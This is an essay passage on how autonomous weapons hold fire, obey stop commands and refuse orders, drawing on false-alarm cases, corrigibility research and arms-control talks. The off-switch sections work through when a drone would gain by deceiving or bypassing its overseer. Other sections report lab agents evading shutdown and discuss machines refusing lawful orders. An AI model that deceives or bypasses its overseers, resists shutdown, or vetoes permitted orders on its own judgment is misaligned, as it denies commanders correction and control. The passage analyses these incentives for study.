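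The absence of alarms also affects trust. When the detector raises no alarm, the chance of an anomaly falls from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 940, so a crew can watch hundreds of uneventful encounters before one goes wrong. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) draws on more than 35 years as a psychologist working on US Army air defence to describe how long periods of success make operators complacent, so that they skip checks they would otherwise make. He thinks people are very poor at monitoring a machine for hours and then stepping in at the right moment. He also warns that operators who distrust the automation can keep it from acting quickly enough against a mass attack.

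### Petrov and the five missiles

On the night of 26 September 1983, a Soviet computer reported that an early-warning satellite had detected a missile launch from the United States. A few minutes later it reported several more, enough for the system to classify the event as a missile attack. According to *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025), the crew on duty checked the equipment and software and found no malfunction, but the visual picture from the satellite did not confirm the launches. Stanislav Petrov, the officer in charge, told the next command centre up the chain that he judged the alarm false.

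He later explained that he thought a surprise attack was unlikely, even in that tense autumn. He also knew that the system was new and that false alarms happened, and he expected a real American attack to involve far more missiles. According to Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm*, the computer had reported five in all, and ground radar, the more reliable source, showed nothing unusual.

Petrov made a correct judgment about the facts, which took some courage, but he is not an example of forbearance because he was not deciding whether to launch anything. Podvig, writing for the Russian Nuclear Forces Project (2022), points out that the alarm had gone up the chain automatically and that at least three levels of command above Petrov would assess it. He considers a catastrophe extremely unlikely in any case, because Soviet procedure was to wait for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory before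 retaliating.

An out-of-distribution detector might have flagged the odd sensor reading. An official commission reportedly blamed the software for mishandling the signal in difficult lighting, and Gizmodo describes sunlight reflecting off high clouds when the satellite, the sun and the missile fields lined up. This was the system's first autumn equinox in formal service, which had begun only nine months earlier. A detector built from the system's records up to then might well have flagged the light as unfamiliar.

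Such a detector would not have flagged the number five as new, because five real launches would have produced five normal signals. The number was suspicious only to someone who knew why a country would start a nuclear war and how it would probably do so.

Another Soviet false alarm shows the difference more clearly. In January 1978, Podvig writes, the commander of a radar unit ran its combat computer in training mode to impress a visiting party official, without telling his superiors. The training data showed a missile attack from China, and the alarm reached the General Staff. The early-warning army's command centre cancelled the alarm about seven minutes before the supposed impact. A detector that compared the data with earlier examples of an attack would probably not have flagged the data as unfamiliar, because people had prepared it to look like an attack.

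### The Patriot shootdowns

On 23 March 2003, an American Patriot missile destroyed a Royal Air Force Tornado returning from Iraq to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) says Patriot's computer had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The Tornado did not answer the battery's friend-or-foe query, most likely because its transponder had lost power. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide and fired in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed. A US investigation found no negligence, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

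The computer's programmers had based its criteria for anti-radiation missiles on missiles from all over the world, so the criteria were very broad, and a Tornado descending to land met them. A detector comparing the track with those criteria would have found a good match and would not have flagged the signal as odd.

The missile explanation was much less plausible, because the track kept to the published speed and height for friendly aircraft returning to that base. Someone with a full picture of the airspace might have noticed this, but the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. Waiting might also have worked, since the Ministry of Defence concluded that Patriot would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. But the crew's training had taught them to engage early and trust the system.

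The second shootdown began with a false radar track. *Machine Failing* (2024) explains that when Patriot radars close to one another followed the same aircraft, their pulses could produce "ghost tracks" that looked like ballistic missiles. Hawley describes how this led to the shootdown. After the Tornado's loss, commanders had ordered the batteries to keep their launchers on standby so that someone could take a second look before firing. When the false track appeared, an officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready", meaning only to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, and the first available launcher fired. The missile searched for a ballistic missile, found a US Navy F/A-18 instead and killed its pilot.

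A detector for odd readings would have had a better chance of working here if its designers had recorded how several radars interfere with one another. A comparison with other sensors might also have shown that nothing was there. Neither check would have helped much unless its alarm kept the launcher from firing. The second look failed because it depended on an officer remembering which mode the batteries were in.

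Some of these dangers were unfamiliar only to the crews. Testers had already recorded them, so no detector was needed to find them. According to *Machine Failing*, operational testing had shown that Patriot might mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but the Army had neither corrected the fault nor included it in operators' training. The Defense Science Board (2005), a Pentagon advisory committee, reported that the friend-or-foe system had also performed poorly in many exercises.

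The Board also reports that in 30 days Patriot engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles amid some 41,000 coalition flights, or more than 4,000 friendly flights for each missile. With about 60 Patriot units watching, there may have been millions of chances to misidentify a friendly aircraft, so even a tiny error rate would eventually kill someone. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory calculated that 18% of Patriot's engagements in the war were against friendly aircraft. Trust in Patriot was well placed against real missiles, since none of the nine caused damage or casualties.

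Trust in Patriot then collapsed. Within about two weeks it went from firing under its own self-defence rules to needing Air Force authorisation for every shot. Hawley thinks this requirement was often impractical against ballistic missiles and effectively removed Patriot from combat.

Distrust of the machine helped in 1983, and it might have saved the Tornado. The Soviet computer and the Patriot both warned of an attack, so an operator who doubted the warning was more likely to hold fire. An out-of-distribution detector's alarm is a reason to hold fire, so an operator who has learned to doubt it is more likely to shoot.

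### Checking the story

Some engineers have tried to automate the kind of check Petrov made. *Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models* (2023) starts with a self-driving car behind a truck that is carrying traffic lights. The car's software detects a stream of traffic lights passing through the car. Trucks and traffic lights are both familiar, and only the combination is strange. The proposed monitor turns what the robot observes into a written description, and a language model judges whether anything in it is out of place.

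A language model may be too slow to run on every video frame. *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (2024) therefore uses a fast program to compare each observation with a store of ordinary experiences. A slower model runs only when the difference is large. It evaluates the consequences and determines whether the robot should take a safe action. For a drone, that action could be to hold fire and climb away.

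The Tornado case shows a weakness in this arrangement, which is that the second program never runs if the first detects nothing unusual. A weapon would need to run the slower check before every shot when there is time, and a minute is probably enough for a current model. The check would also need information that the Patriot battery had no good way to receive. A language model given the return routes and the flight schedule might have flagged a supposed missile that flew like a landing aircraft.

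A plausibility check can also rule out a real attack, because real attacks are sometimes implausible. Israeli intelligence considered an Egyptian and Syrian attack unlikely until almost the day it came in October 1973. Petrov's reasoning would have failed against an enemy who opened with five missiles. It was still good reasoning, because waiting did the Soviet Union little harm and believing the alarm might have done a great deal.

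### Enemies who exploit restraint

If a weapon holds fire whenever it sees something unfamiliar, an enemy who finds out has a reason to make his forces look unfamiliar. He could hang mirrors on his tanks or disguise them as farm machinery. If the weapon also spares anything marked with a red cross, he could paint one on a lorry full of shells. Soldiers fall for tricks too, but a trick that fools one soldier won't necessarily fool the rest of the army, whereas it may fool every drone with the same software.

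The law deals with some of this. Article 37 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions prohibits perfidy, which means killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by inviting him to rely on a legal protection and then betraying that reliance. Its examples include faking surrender or wounds and pretending to be a civilian. Article 38 prohibits misuse of the red cross and other protective signs, even if nobody dies.

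It seems that fooling a drone can be perfidy even if software has no confidence to betray, because the people who programmed the drone to respect surrender are relying on the enemy's honesty. Even if it were not perfidy, misusing the red cross would still be banned, since that ban does not depend on what the other side believes.

The mirrors, however, are lawful under Article 37, which expressly allows ruses such as camouflage and decoys and does not require a tank to look like the images in an enemy's training data. The law therefore does not prohibit manufactured anomalies, which are likely to be the more common trick.

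Unusual disguises could be effective. Suppose that 400 of the drone's 1,000 encounters are with enemy vehicles, and the enemy disguises half of these so oddly that the detector flags 90% of them. The drone will hold fire on 180 of the disguised vehicles, compared with about 10 before they were disguised. Its commander can make the detector less sensitive so that the drone attacks most of these vehicles again, but it will then also attack more harvesters, putting more farmers at risk.

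A better technical response to disguise is for the drone to use the time it gains by holding fire to follow the vehicle, fly lower, look from another side or switch to a thermal camera. A disguise that fools one camera from above may not hide the heat of a tank's engine, and the enemy has to fool every sensor at once. The drone can also report the vehicle's position so that someone else can decide whether to attack it. Once engineers understand a trick, they can retrain the classifier to recognise it and send the correction to every drone in the next update.

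Protective signs need more care, because treating them as suspect kills people who use them honestly. An ambulance can lose its protection if soldiers fire from it, but the Geneva Conventions generally require a warning first, which a drone cannot easily give. The misuse of one ambulance also does not make the next one a lawful target. If designers leave such cases to people, some lorries carrying ammunition under a red cross will get through, as some already get past soldiers who obey the law.

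Restraint is easiest to exploit in air defence, because a battery may have only one chance to fire, whereas a drone that holds fire on a disguised lorry can often look again. If Iraq had been able to make Patriot hold fire by creating false anomalies, some of the nine ballistic missiles might have reached their targets.

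## Obeying a stop command and stopping without one

Coded rules, confidence thresholds and anomaly detectors are built into the weapon and can keep it from firing. A person can also stop an attack, but only if the weapon accepts the command. Corrigibility is a system's disposition to let the people responsible for it stop or correct it.

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) lists four requirements for very capable AI. An armed drone that met them would tolerate its operators' attempts to switch it off or alter it, and would preferably help. It would not mislead them, for example by leaving a school out of its video report. If its radio receiver broke, it would repair the receiver or at least report the fault. If it handed its target to a second drone, the stop command would have to work on that drone too.

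None of these requirements limits whom the drone shoots before the command arrives. A fully corrigible drone could attack every lawful target it found for an hour and then stop the instant someone told it to. Conversely, a drone could pass up many shots by its own rules and still ignore its commander. There are four possible combinations:

| | Holds back unprompted | Never holds back unprompted |
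|---|---|---|
| Obeys stop commands | A drone declines to fire at a man it cannot see clearly, and flies home when its commander calls off the mission | A sentry gun fires at anything that moves in its area until someone switches it off |
| Does not obey them | A drone spares retreating soldiers but keeps attacking a rocket launcher after an order to stop, because it calculates that the rockets will hit a town | The drones in the Chasiv Yar test, which by their developer's account had no link and killed whatever they saw |

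If the drone attacking the rocket launcher is wrong, perhaps because a ceasefire began ten minutes ago, nobody can correct it. It may still look more attractive than the sentry gun, because it applies some standards of its own and could be right about the town.

### Why a machine might resist its off switch

Making a sentry gun obey an off switch is ordinary engineering. Soares and colleagues were worried about machines that can plan and could therefore consider disabling the switch or persuading people not to press it. A machine whose goal is to destroy as many radars as possible will usually destroy more if nobody switches it off, so it has a reason to prevent shutdown even if it doesn't fear death.

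An obvious remedy is to give the machine points for shutting down when told to, but it is hard to choose how many. Suppose a completed mission is worth 10 points and there is a 30% chance that the commander will call it off. The machine can cut that chance to 10% by sending a misleading report, which lowers the mission's score by 1 point.

If shutting down is worth 2 points, an honest report has an expected score of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 2 = 7.6 and a misleading one has 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 2 = 8.3, so the machine does better by deceiving its commander. If shutting down is worth 20 points, it does better by getting itself stopped. Soares and colleagues point out that it might then deliberately do something harmful so that people would press the button.

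At exactly 10 points, the honest report scores 10 and the misleading one 9.1. The machine is indifferent to whether anyone presses the button, so it has no reason to give up points to influence that in either direction. But it also has no reason to fix a broken receiver, and doing so was one of the four requirements.

Soares and colleagues also considered penalising deception directly. They thought a machine with a reason to deceive would look for methods the penalty didn't cover. They wanted a machine that shuts down when told, neither prevents nor provokes the command, builds only successors that also obey shutdown commands, and otherwise does its job normally. They found no design that met all these conditions. Ten years later, *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) reported little progress on goals that are both useful and corrigible.

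In laboratory tests since 2025, some AI agents have bypassed a shutdown mechanism to finish a task, sometimes despite instructions to allow the shutdown. Other models complied, and the wording of the instructions made a large difference. The tests involved computer tasks rather than attacks, but a military that builds a weapon around such a model should not rely on a written instruction to stop.

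A developer could instead fit a separate receiver that cuts power to the firing circuit whether or not the model cooperates. Soares and colleagues regard this kind of fix as second best, because a sufficiently clever machine might find a way around it. It seems good enough for a small drone whose software cannot alter its wiring.

### The off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) made a robot uncertain whether its own plan was any good, instead of rewarding it for accepting shutdown. A person's decision to stop the robot would then give it useful information.

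In the game, the robot moves first and has three options. It can act at once, bypassing the human. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can announce its plan and wait for the human to either let it go ahead or switch it off. The robot aims to get the best result for the human, but it does not know for certain what the human would think of the plan.

Suppose the robot is a drone proposing to attack a vehicle. There is a 0.99 probability that the attack is worth +10, because the vehicle is a rocket launcher, and a 0.01 probability that it is worth −200, because the vehicle is a bus. If the drone acts at once, the expected value is

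0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 200 = 7.9

If it waits for an overseer who never makes a mistake, the overseer approves the attack on the launcher and stops the attack on the bus:

0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × 0 = 9.9

The difference of 2 is the expected harm the overseer prevents. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved more generally that, with a perfectly rational human, waiting is never worse than the alternatives and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the plan could turn out either good or bad.

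Real overseers make mistakes. Let e be the probability that the overseer makes the wrong decision, whichever way the case lies. The overseer then blocks a good attack with probability e and approves a bad one with probability e, so waiting is worth

9.9 × (1 − e) − 2 × e = 9.9 − 11.9e

This is higher than 7.9 as long as e is below 2/11.9, or about 17%. If the overseer errs more often than that, the drone gets a better expected result by ignoring it.

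An overseer who approves everything prevents no harm, but the drone loses nothing by asking, since waiting is still worth 7.9. If the overseer instead catches every bus but also blocks a quarter of the attacks on launchers, the value of waiting falls to about 7.4. By these figures, the drone has more reason to bypass this cautious overseer than the one who approves everything.

This complicates forbearance, because an operator who spares a quarter of lawful targets out of mercy produces the same figures as one who blocks a quarter of good attacks by mistake. In the game as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define it, the value of an attack is its value to the human, so the robot should learn from an act of mercy that it had overestimated that value. But if designers have fixed the value of a destroyed launcher at +10, the drone can only treat the operator's mercy as an error.

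The result also depends on how confident the drone is. If its confidence is 0.999 instead of 0.99, acting at once is worth 9.79 and waiting for a perfect overseer is worth 9.99. The drone should then bypass any overseer who errs in more than about 2% of cases. If it is certain that the attack is good, any chance that the overseer will block it is enough reason to bypass them. An overconfident classifier therefore makes a weapon harder to stop as well as more likely to hit the wrong target.

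*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion in a model where the human first communicates a preference and the robot estimates the human's values from it. When the human is not fully rational, the robot will leave its off switch working only if it remains uncertain about those values. But Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot becomes less useful when it is more uncertain than the evidence justifies, and that the loss grows as it has more actions to choose from, so designers cannot simply make it as uncertain as possible.

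Their own example of an unreliable overseer is a toddler riding alone in a driverless car, who should not be able to switch it off. That reasoning is sensible for a toddler, but in a weapon it makes the commander's power to stop an attack depend on the machine's estimate of the commander's competence. If that estimate falls during a battle, perhaps because of a few odd orders, the machine may stop obeying just when the commander has new information that the machine lacks.

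Soares and colleagues had already raised a deeper objection to relying on uncertainty. A machine that is unsure what people want may still have a mistaken method of finding out, and it will not let them correct that method. If designers make a drone infer its commander's wishes only from the number of vehicles destroyed on past missions, a stop command will not change its estimate of those wishes.

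### What the game leaves out

The game doesn't account for time, but the launcher may drive into a tunnel while the drone waits for an answer. With the figures above, acting at once has the higher expected value if more than about 20% of the launchers would escape during the wait, even when the overseer is perfect.

It also leaves out jamming. Suppose the drone asks, but with probability j no answer arrives. If the drone holds fire when it hears nothing, asking a perfect overseer is worth 9.9 × (1 − j), which drops below 7.9 once j passes about 20%. If the drone fires when it hears nothing, asking is worth 9.9 − 2j, which never drops below 7.9. A designer who cared only about the expected score would therefore have the drone fire when no answer arrives, and an enemy with a jammer could cut off the overseer while the drone kept firing. To avoid this, the designer has to make holding fire the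 default and accept a lower score, as with the fixed confidence threshold for a drone that loses its link.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge another gap. In their game, the robot can learn whether its plan is good only from the human's decision. If it had another source of information, it might have reason to disable the switch, look for itself and then decide. A drone with a camera has one, since it can fly closer to the vehicle.

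Finally, the overseer may want the wrong thing. The robot in the game tries to do what the human values, so if a commander wants prisoners shot, shooting them is a good plan by that standard and the commander will let it proceed. Waiting for approval protects the prisoners only if someone else can intervene or the weapon can refuse the order.

Definitions of corrigibility differ on which instructions an agent must obey. Soares and colleagues define it in terms of correction and shutdown. In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) require a corrigible agent to follow a human overseer's instructions without inappropriately influencing the overseer. Read literally, that would include an instruction to fire. The narrower definition is safer for weapons because it allows a machine to refuse some orders to shoot while still obeying every order to stop.

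### Anyone can stop it, nobody alone can fire it

That difference can become a general rule that anyone responsible for a weapon may stop an attack, but no single person or machine can force one. Arkin's two-person rule for overriding the ethical governor had a similar aim.

The case for treating the two commands differently is that a drone that wrongly holds fire can often shoot later, but nobody can undo a killing. The rule also limits the harm a thief or a fault can do. Someone who steals one operator's codes can disarm the weapon, which may be serious, but cannot make it attack a town.

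The rule lets each party in the chain of command decline an attack without showing that it would be unlawful. If the machine counts as a party, it has the same authority, but that authority does not give it a reason to decline.

Every additional party also blocks some good attacks. Suppose that each party catches 80% of mistaken attacks and wrongly stops 5% of good ones, and that their errors are independent. Using the values from the off-switch game, with a second column for a much worse mistake, the results are:

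| Parties who can stop an attack | Good attacks that proceed | Mistaken attacks that proceed | Expected value if a mistake costs 200 | Expected value if a mistake costs 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 7.9 | −10.1 |
| 1 | 95% | 20% | 9.0 | 5.4 |
| 2 | 90% | 4% | 8.9 | 8.1 |
| 3 | 86% | 0.8% | 8.5 | 8.3 |

If the harm from a mistake is set at 200, one overseer is best, and a second does slightly more harm than good. If it is set at 2,000, even a third is worth having. The rule therefore makes most sense for weapons that could cause a catastrophe. The benefit also depends heavily on the overseers making mistakes independently. Three officers looking at the same blurred video will tend to make the same mistake, so the third may add little except delay.

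The table gives a blocked attack a value of zero. That is reasonable for a drone following a convoy, but an air-defence battery that holds fire on a real missile may lose the base it defends. In 2003 Patriot engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. If one party had to consent to each launch and wrongly refused 5% of the time, the chance that at least one of nine missiles would go unengaged would be about 37%. With three such parties, it would be about 75%. Each consent would also use up part of a very short warning time.

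A military could reduce this drawback by getting consent in advance. Two officers might jointly authorise a ship's guns to fire automatically at incoming missiles for the next six hours, while anyone on duty could still stop them. No single party would have compelled the attack. But the officers would have approved a category of target rather than a particular shot, and the guns would fire unless someone intervened. That seems a reasonable trade-off at sea, where a fast object diving at a warship is very unlikely to be anything but a missile. It would be a bad one over a village, where the category might be "armed man", which could include civilians.

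### What the official rules require

The 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, requires designers to build weapons that complete an engagement within the time, area and other limits that the commander and operator intended. A weapon that cannot do so must, without waiting for a stop command, end the engagement or get further input from an operator before continuing. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Arms Control Association, July/August 2026) treats that version as current.

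Under this clause, a drone with orders to search a valley for thirty minutes would have to quit or ask to continue when the time ran out. If the enemy were jamming its radio, it could only quit. The clause is stricter here than a comparison of expected costs, under which the drone might carry on. The clause works only as well as the weapon can detect that it has reached a limit. A clock and a position fix are enough for time and area, but a limit such as "only while no civilians are nearby" is no more reliable than the classifier that identifies civilians. The drone may also fire at every lawful target in the valley until the thirty minutes are up.

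In June 2026, the US Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would put more of this into law. According to the Arms Control Association, the bill would require autonomous weapons to allow supervision by human operators, include methods for "intervention or termination", and have fail-safe mechanisms that enable manual control. The committee mostly followed a bill by the Democratic senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, which drew heavily on a proposal by Senator Mark Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam. Senators Adam Schiff, Elissa Slotkin and Kirsten Gillibrand introduced separate bills around the same time.

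The draft largely endorses autonomous weapons and urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of them and of military AI. According to the Association, it categorically bans autonomy only in decisions to launch or detonate nuclear weapons. For everything else, it relies on people being able to step in, but a fail-safe that hands control to an operator does not help if the communication link has failed.

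Two less prominent provisions could be more useful for studying restraint. Weapons would have to record the data and logic behind their choice of targets, and the Pentagon would have to maintain a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. If the target records also covered shots the weapon did not take, investigators could tell whether it held fire because of a veto, a low confidence score or a stop command. The draft would make the Pentagon's operational test office responsible for checking that weapons work as expected against adaptive enemies, in the same year that the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

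Negotiators in Geneva have discussed a deactivation requirement for all states. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the United Nations expert group's draft as of that December, has a clause under which states should ensure that people can deactivate an autonomous weapon in good time "and/or" that the weapon can destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself. Other clauses would have states limit where and how long a weapon operates and how many attacks it makes. Another would prevent the weapon from significantly changing its mission parameters without human intervention, which is close to one of the aims of corrigibility.

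Because of the "and/or", a state could comply by building a drone with no radio that blows itself up after an hour. The drone would stop without a command, but only when the hour was up, so it would keep attacking if a ceasefire began in the fifth minute. If it blew up over a village, it might also kill people. Soares and colleagues admit that defining safe shutdown is itself a hard problem, and they assume a solution in their model.

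States were still negotiating the clause, or something like it, in the summer of 2026. In August the ICRC urged them to keep the draft's specific measures for human judgment and control without losing detail. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a statement to the group on 1 September, asked states to retain the ability to deactivate or neutralise the weapon.

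The group adopted its final report by consensus three days later, after late changes. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) blames Russia and the United States, among others, for weakening the text. It lists cuts to references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Deactivation is not on that list, which is weak evidence that the clause survived. The cuts to predictability and reliability also matter for stopping, because a commander who cannot predict what a weapon will do may not realise in time that it needs a stop command.

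States also disagree about what the remaining language on human control requires. Türkiye says in a United Nations transcript from September that the text does not require direct human control throughout a weapon's use. In the transcript of a preparatory meeting for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Russia accepts that human control is important but wants each state to choose its form. Austria regrets the deletion of important paragraphs and calls for negotiations on a protocol.

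Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, reports that the November review conference produced no mandate to negotiate a binding ban. No treaty therefore requires an autonomous weapon to have an off switch, and a state that wants to build a weapon without a radio can cite enemy jamming as its reason.

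## Refusing an order to fire

A weapon that obeys every order to stop may still refuse an order to fire. If a person has chosen the target and given the order, refusing means disobeying someone with authority over the weapon, so its designers have to decide on what grounds it may refuse.

### A missile that recognises a red cross

Galliott and Scholz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons*, propose a very short list of grounds for refusal. Their design, MinAI ("minimally-just" artificial intelligence), adds a simple suppressor to a weapon. The suppressor cancels an attack if the sensors detect a protected symbol, a protected site, or people who are surrendering or otherwise out of the fight. Engineers would hard-code these rules instead of writing new ones for each mission. Because people supply the target, the suppressor could go into an ordinary guided missile.

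Suppose an officer orders a missile strike on a building that the target list describes as a warehouse. As the missile approaches, its camera picks up a large red cross on the roof. The missile's instructions don't mention a cross, so it abandons the attack, follows a failsafe plan such as steering into open ground, and records what it did.

MinAI reacts only to protected objects that are *unexpected*, and the people who plan the attack decide what is expected. Galliott and Scholz included this condition partly to deal with enemies who misuse protective signs. If planners know about a building's red cross and have concluded that the building is really an ammunition store, the missile continues its attack. But an officer who wants to bomb a working hospital could presumably list its red cross as expected too, so MinAI guards against mistakes much more than against crimes.

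Galliott and Scholz prefer MinAI to a full governor such as Arkin's. They think a governor's more complex reasoning, especially about conflicts between rules, is more likely to introduce fatal errors. Recognising a red cross takes far less interpretation. They also argue that MinAI keeps moral decisions closer to the people who design and operate the weapon, and that engineers could build it with technology that already existed in 2018. They think a full governor may do good in some circumstances, but that nobody has a duty to build one.

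The point about errors is persuasive. If the suppressor misses a red cross, the missile hits the building, as it would have without the suppressor. If it detects a cross that isn't there, the military loses a missile and perhaps an important target. The suppressor can make things worse for civilians only if the diverted missile lands on someone, or if planners become careless because they trust it.

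The drawback is that most civilians carry no protective symbol. Galliott and Scholz hope AI could prevent incidents such as a guided bomb hitting a railway bridge as a passenger train crosses it. A passenger train has no red cross and isn't surrendering, so the suppressor would need another rule to protect it. Each such rule makes the design a little more like the governor they wanted to avoid.

### Whether robots should refuse orders

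In *The Duty to Take Precautions in Hostilities, and the Disobeying of Orders*, Grimal and Pollard (2021) would allow machines to refuse much more. They start from what armies expect of soldiers, which varies by country. In the United States, a soldier may disobey an order only if it is clearly unlawful. German practice allows more refusals. In 2005 a court there acquitted a major who had refused an order connected with a war of doubtful legality, ruling that the constitution protected his freedom of conscience.

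Soldiers who think an order is wrong have many reasons to obey it, including loyalty to their unit and fear of looking like cowards or being court-martialled. A machine has none of these reasons. It also has no conscience or life to protect, so Grimal and Pollard think preventing a wrong is the only one of the usual reasons for refusing that applies to it directly.

They propose that a machine check each order in stages:

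1. It authenticates the order.
2. It checks whether the target is military, whether the expected civilian harm is excessive, and whether the attackers have taken all practicable precautions.
3. It checks the order against other treaties, military manuals and rules of engagement, and looks for signs that the officer is acting out of revenge or fear.
4. It either lets the order through or refuses it.

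A refusal can be passive, active or preventative. In a passive refusal, the machine tells the officer what is wrong and allows a similar order. In an active refusal, it rejects the order immediately but still allows similar ones. In a preventative refusal, it also blocks similar orders in future.

Their most extreme scenario is a nuclear launch. Two nuclear powers are at war, and the president of one orders a strike. The order reaches the commander of a submarine and a general who oversees at least two other launch sites. Then all communications fail. A machine on the submarine has to assess an order that nobody can now explain or withdraw.

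The system first confirms the launch code. If it has evidence that the target is the civilian population, it refuses. If the target is military, it considers the expected civilian deaths, but Grimal and Pollard suggest it might accept these if strategic command has authorised them. It then asks whether some other weapon would achieve a similar result. If so, it should prevent the launch, at least until more information arrives. If it had established before the link failed that the country had already tried every other suitable means, it would go on to check the rules of engagement for nuclear weapons. If it found nothing wrong there, the order would have to be followed.

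A machine that refused only clearly unlawful orders would probably allow the nuclear launch even if a conventional weapon would be enough. A machine that used the broadest standard for refusal, which includes human dignity and the chance of success, would stop almost any nuclear launch. Grimal and Pollard think this standard gives humanitarian concerns too much weight.

Grimal and Pollard recommend passive refusal if the machine detects that someone may have altered an order or given it maliciously. The machine would give "a word of caution", and people would keep control of strategy. They doubt that states would accept preventative refusal, though it seems the obvious answer.

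That recommendation is hard to reconcile with the lost communications, because the president can't repeat the order. If the submarine's commander can repeat it instead, the machine's refusal is only advice. If only the president can, the "passive" refusal blocks the launch for as long as the link is down. The refusal also wouldn't stop the general's missiles, which is partly why Grimal and Pollard think such checks are most useful near the top of the chain of command, before the order goes out to several places.

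The treatment of civilian deaths is a bigger weakness. A mistake here would kill the most people, yet the machine may end up relying on the judgment of the command whose order it is supposed to check.

### Whether being stopped counts as obeying the law

Holland Michel (2026), in *Autonomous Refusal in Lethal Weapons*, an essay for the Center for War Studies, argues that refusal has a cost even when the machine is right. His argument runs roughly as follows:

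1. Autonomous weapons will increasingly be able to reject instructions in order to serve legal and moral goals.
2. Complying with the law means deliberately following it when one could have broken it.
3. If a weapon blocks someone's unlawful order, the lawful outcome did not come from that person's choice. The person has not complied, even though the law has not quite been broken either.
4. The more closely a weapon's refusals follow the law, the less capacity its user has to comply.
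5. Lawful use of autonomous weapons is widely thought to depend on people having that capacity.
6. So weapons that refuse unlawful orders make it harder to meet the standards for lawful use.

Holland Michel accepts that the practical consequences might be the same as if the person had chosen to obey the law. He objects that the person's agency, meaning the capacity to follow the law deliberately, has been compromised.

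To test this, suppose a soldier aims his rifle at a prisoner and pulls the trigger, but the safety catch is on. He has not complied with the law, so the third step is right. But the catch did not take away his ability to comply, because he could have lowered the rifle.

The fourth step is therefore doubtful. An officer who checks her targets and never orders a strike on a hospital complies with the law whether or not her missiles contain MinAI. The suppressor stops an unlawful order from succeeding, but she still decides what to order. Similarly, a customer who walks past a locked bank vault with no thought of robbing it obeys the law, even though he couldn't have opened the vault.

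Holland Michel could reply that a safety catch does not assess whether a shot is lawful and that the soldier can release it. A machine that explains its objection and waits is more like a navigator who tells the pilot that the building below is a hospital. If the pilot then breaks off the attack, he has complied with the law, and the objection helped him do it. If the navigator grabs the controls instead, the hospital survives, but the pilot has not chosen to spare it.

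The same is true of a refusal that the commander can override on the record. The missile reports a red cross, the commander either cancels the strike or confirms it under her name, and investigators can later see which she did. This largely answers Holland Michel. But a commander determined to bomb the hospital can still do so, even though the record would be good evidence at a trial. A refusal nobody can override is surely better for the patients, even if it leaves the commander with less of a claim to have obeyed the law.

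Refusal could still damage agency through habit. Officers may stop checking orders carefully because they assume the machine will refuse anything unlawful. Suppose a careful officer catches 90% of mistaken targets and the machine independently catches 80%. Then 10% of the mistakes get through without the machine and 2% get through with it. If the officer stops checking, 20% get through, which is worse than having no machine. Militaries could test for this practical danger by giving officers mistaken targets while the machine is switched off.

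It also matters who wanted the refusal. Wood (2025), in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, argues that people can keep control and responsibility if they use military AI to extend their own will. A commander who switches on a suppressor to avoid hitting a hospital by mistake is using it in that way. When it cancels her strike, it carries out her earlier, more considered intention. That is much less true if the manufacturer installed the suppressor against her wishes.

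### Who may set limits on lawful orders

Few people would object in principle to a machine that refused a plainly unlawful order, although they might doubt that it could recognize one. Refusing a lawful order is harder to justify, because the law permits the attack, someone with authority wants it, and the machine would be enforcing a limit that came from neither the law nor that person.

Grimal and Pollard would take most of those limits from the state's own rules of engagement. Their machine could, for instance, refuse an otherwise lawful attack inside a no-strike zone. It would be enforcing senior commanders' policy against a more junior commander, as a military police officer might. They add that national doctrine can make the machine stricter than international law but not more lenient, so a government could not make it accept torture by redefining the term.

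They also want the machine to reject an order that complies with the law of war if the officer gave it out of revenge or to protect himself. This other veto seems a poor rule for a machine. Two officers might order the same strike on the same tank, one calmly and one in a rage over a dead friend. The machine would have to read their minds to tell the orders apart, and the tank would be an equally good target in both cases. An angry officer is more likely to be wrong about the target, but that is a reason to check the target again rather than to refuse the order.

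A supplier can also set limits by refusing to sell its software for certain uses, writing restrictions into the contract, or training a model to decline certain requests. These limits differ from rules of engagement because a private company imposes them on a government's otherwise lawful use of the product.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In 2026 this became a public dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude. Their $200 million contract dates from July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed an AI strategy for the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War (2026). The strategy requires officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services, according to Defense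 One (2026).

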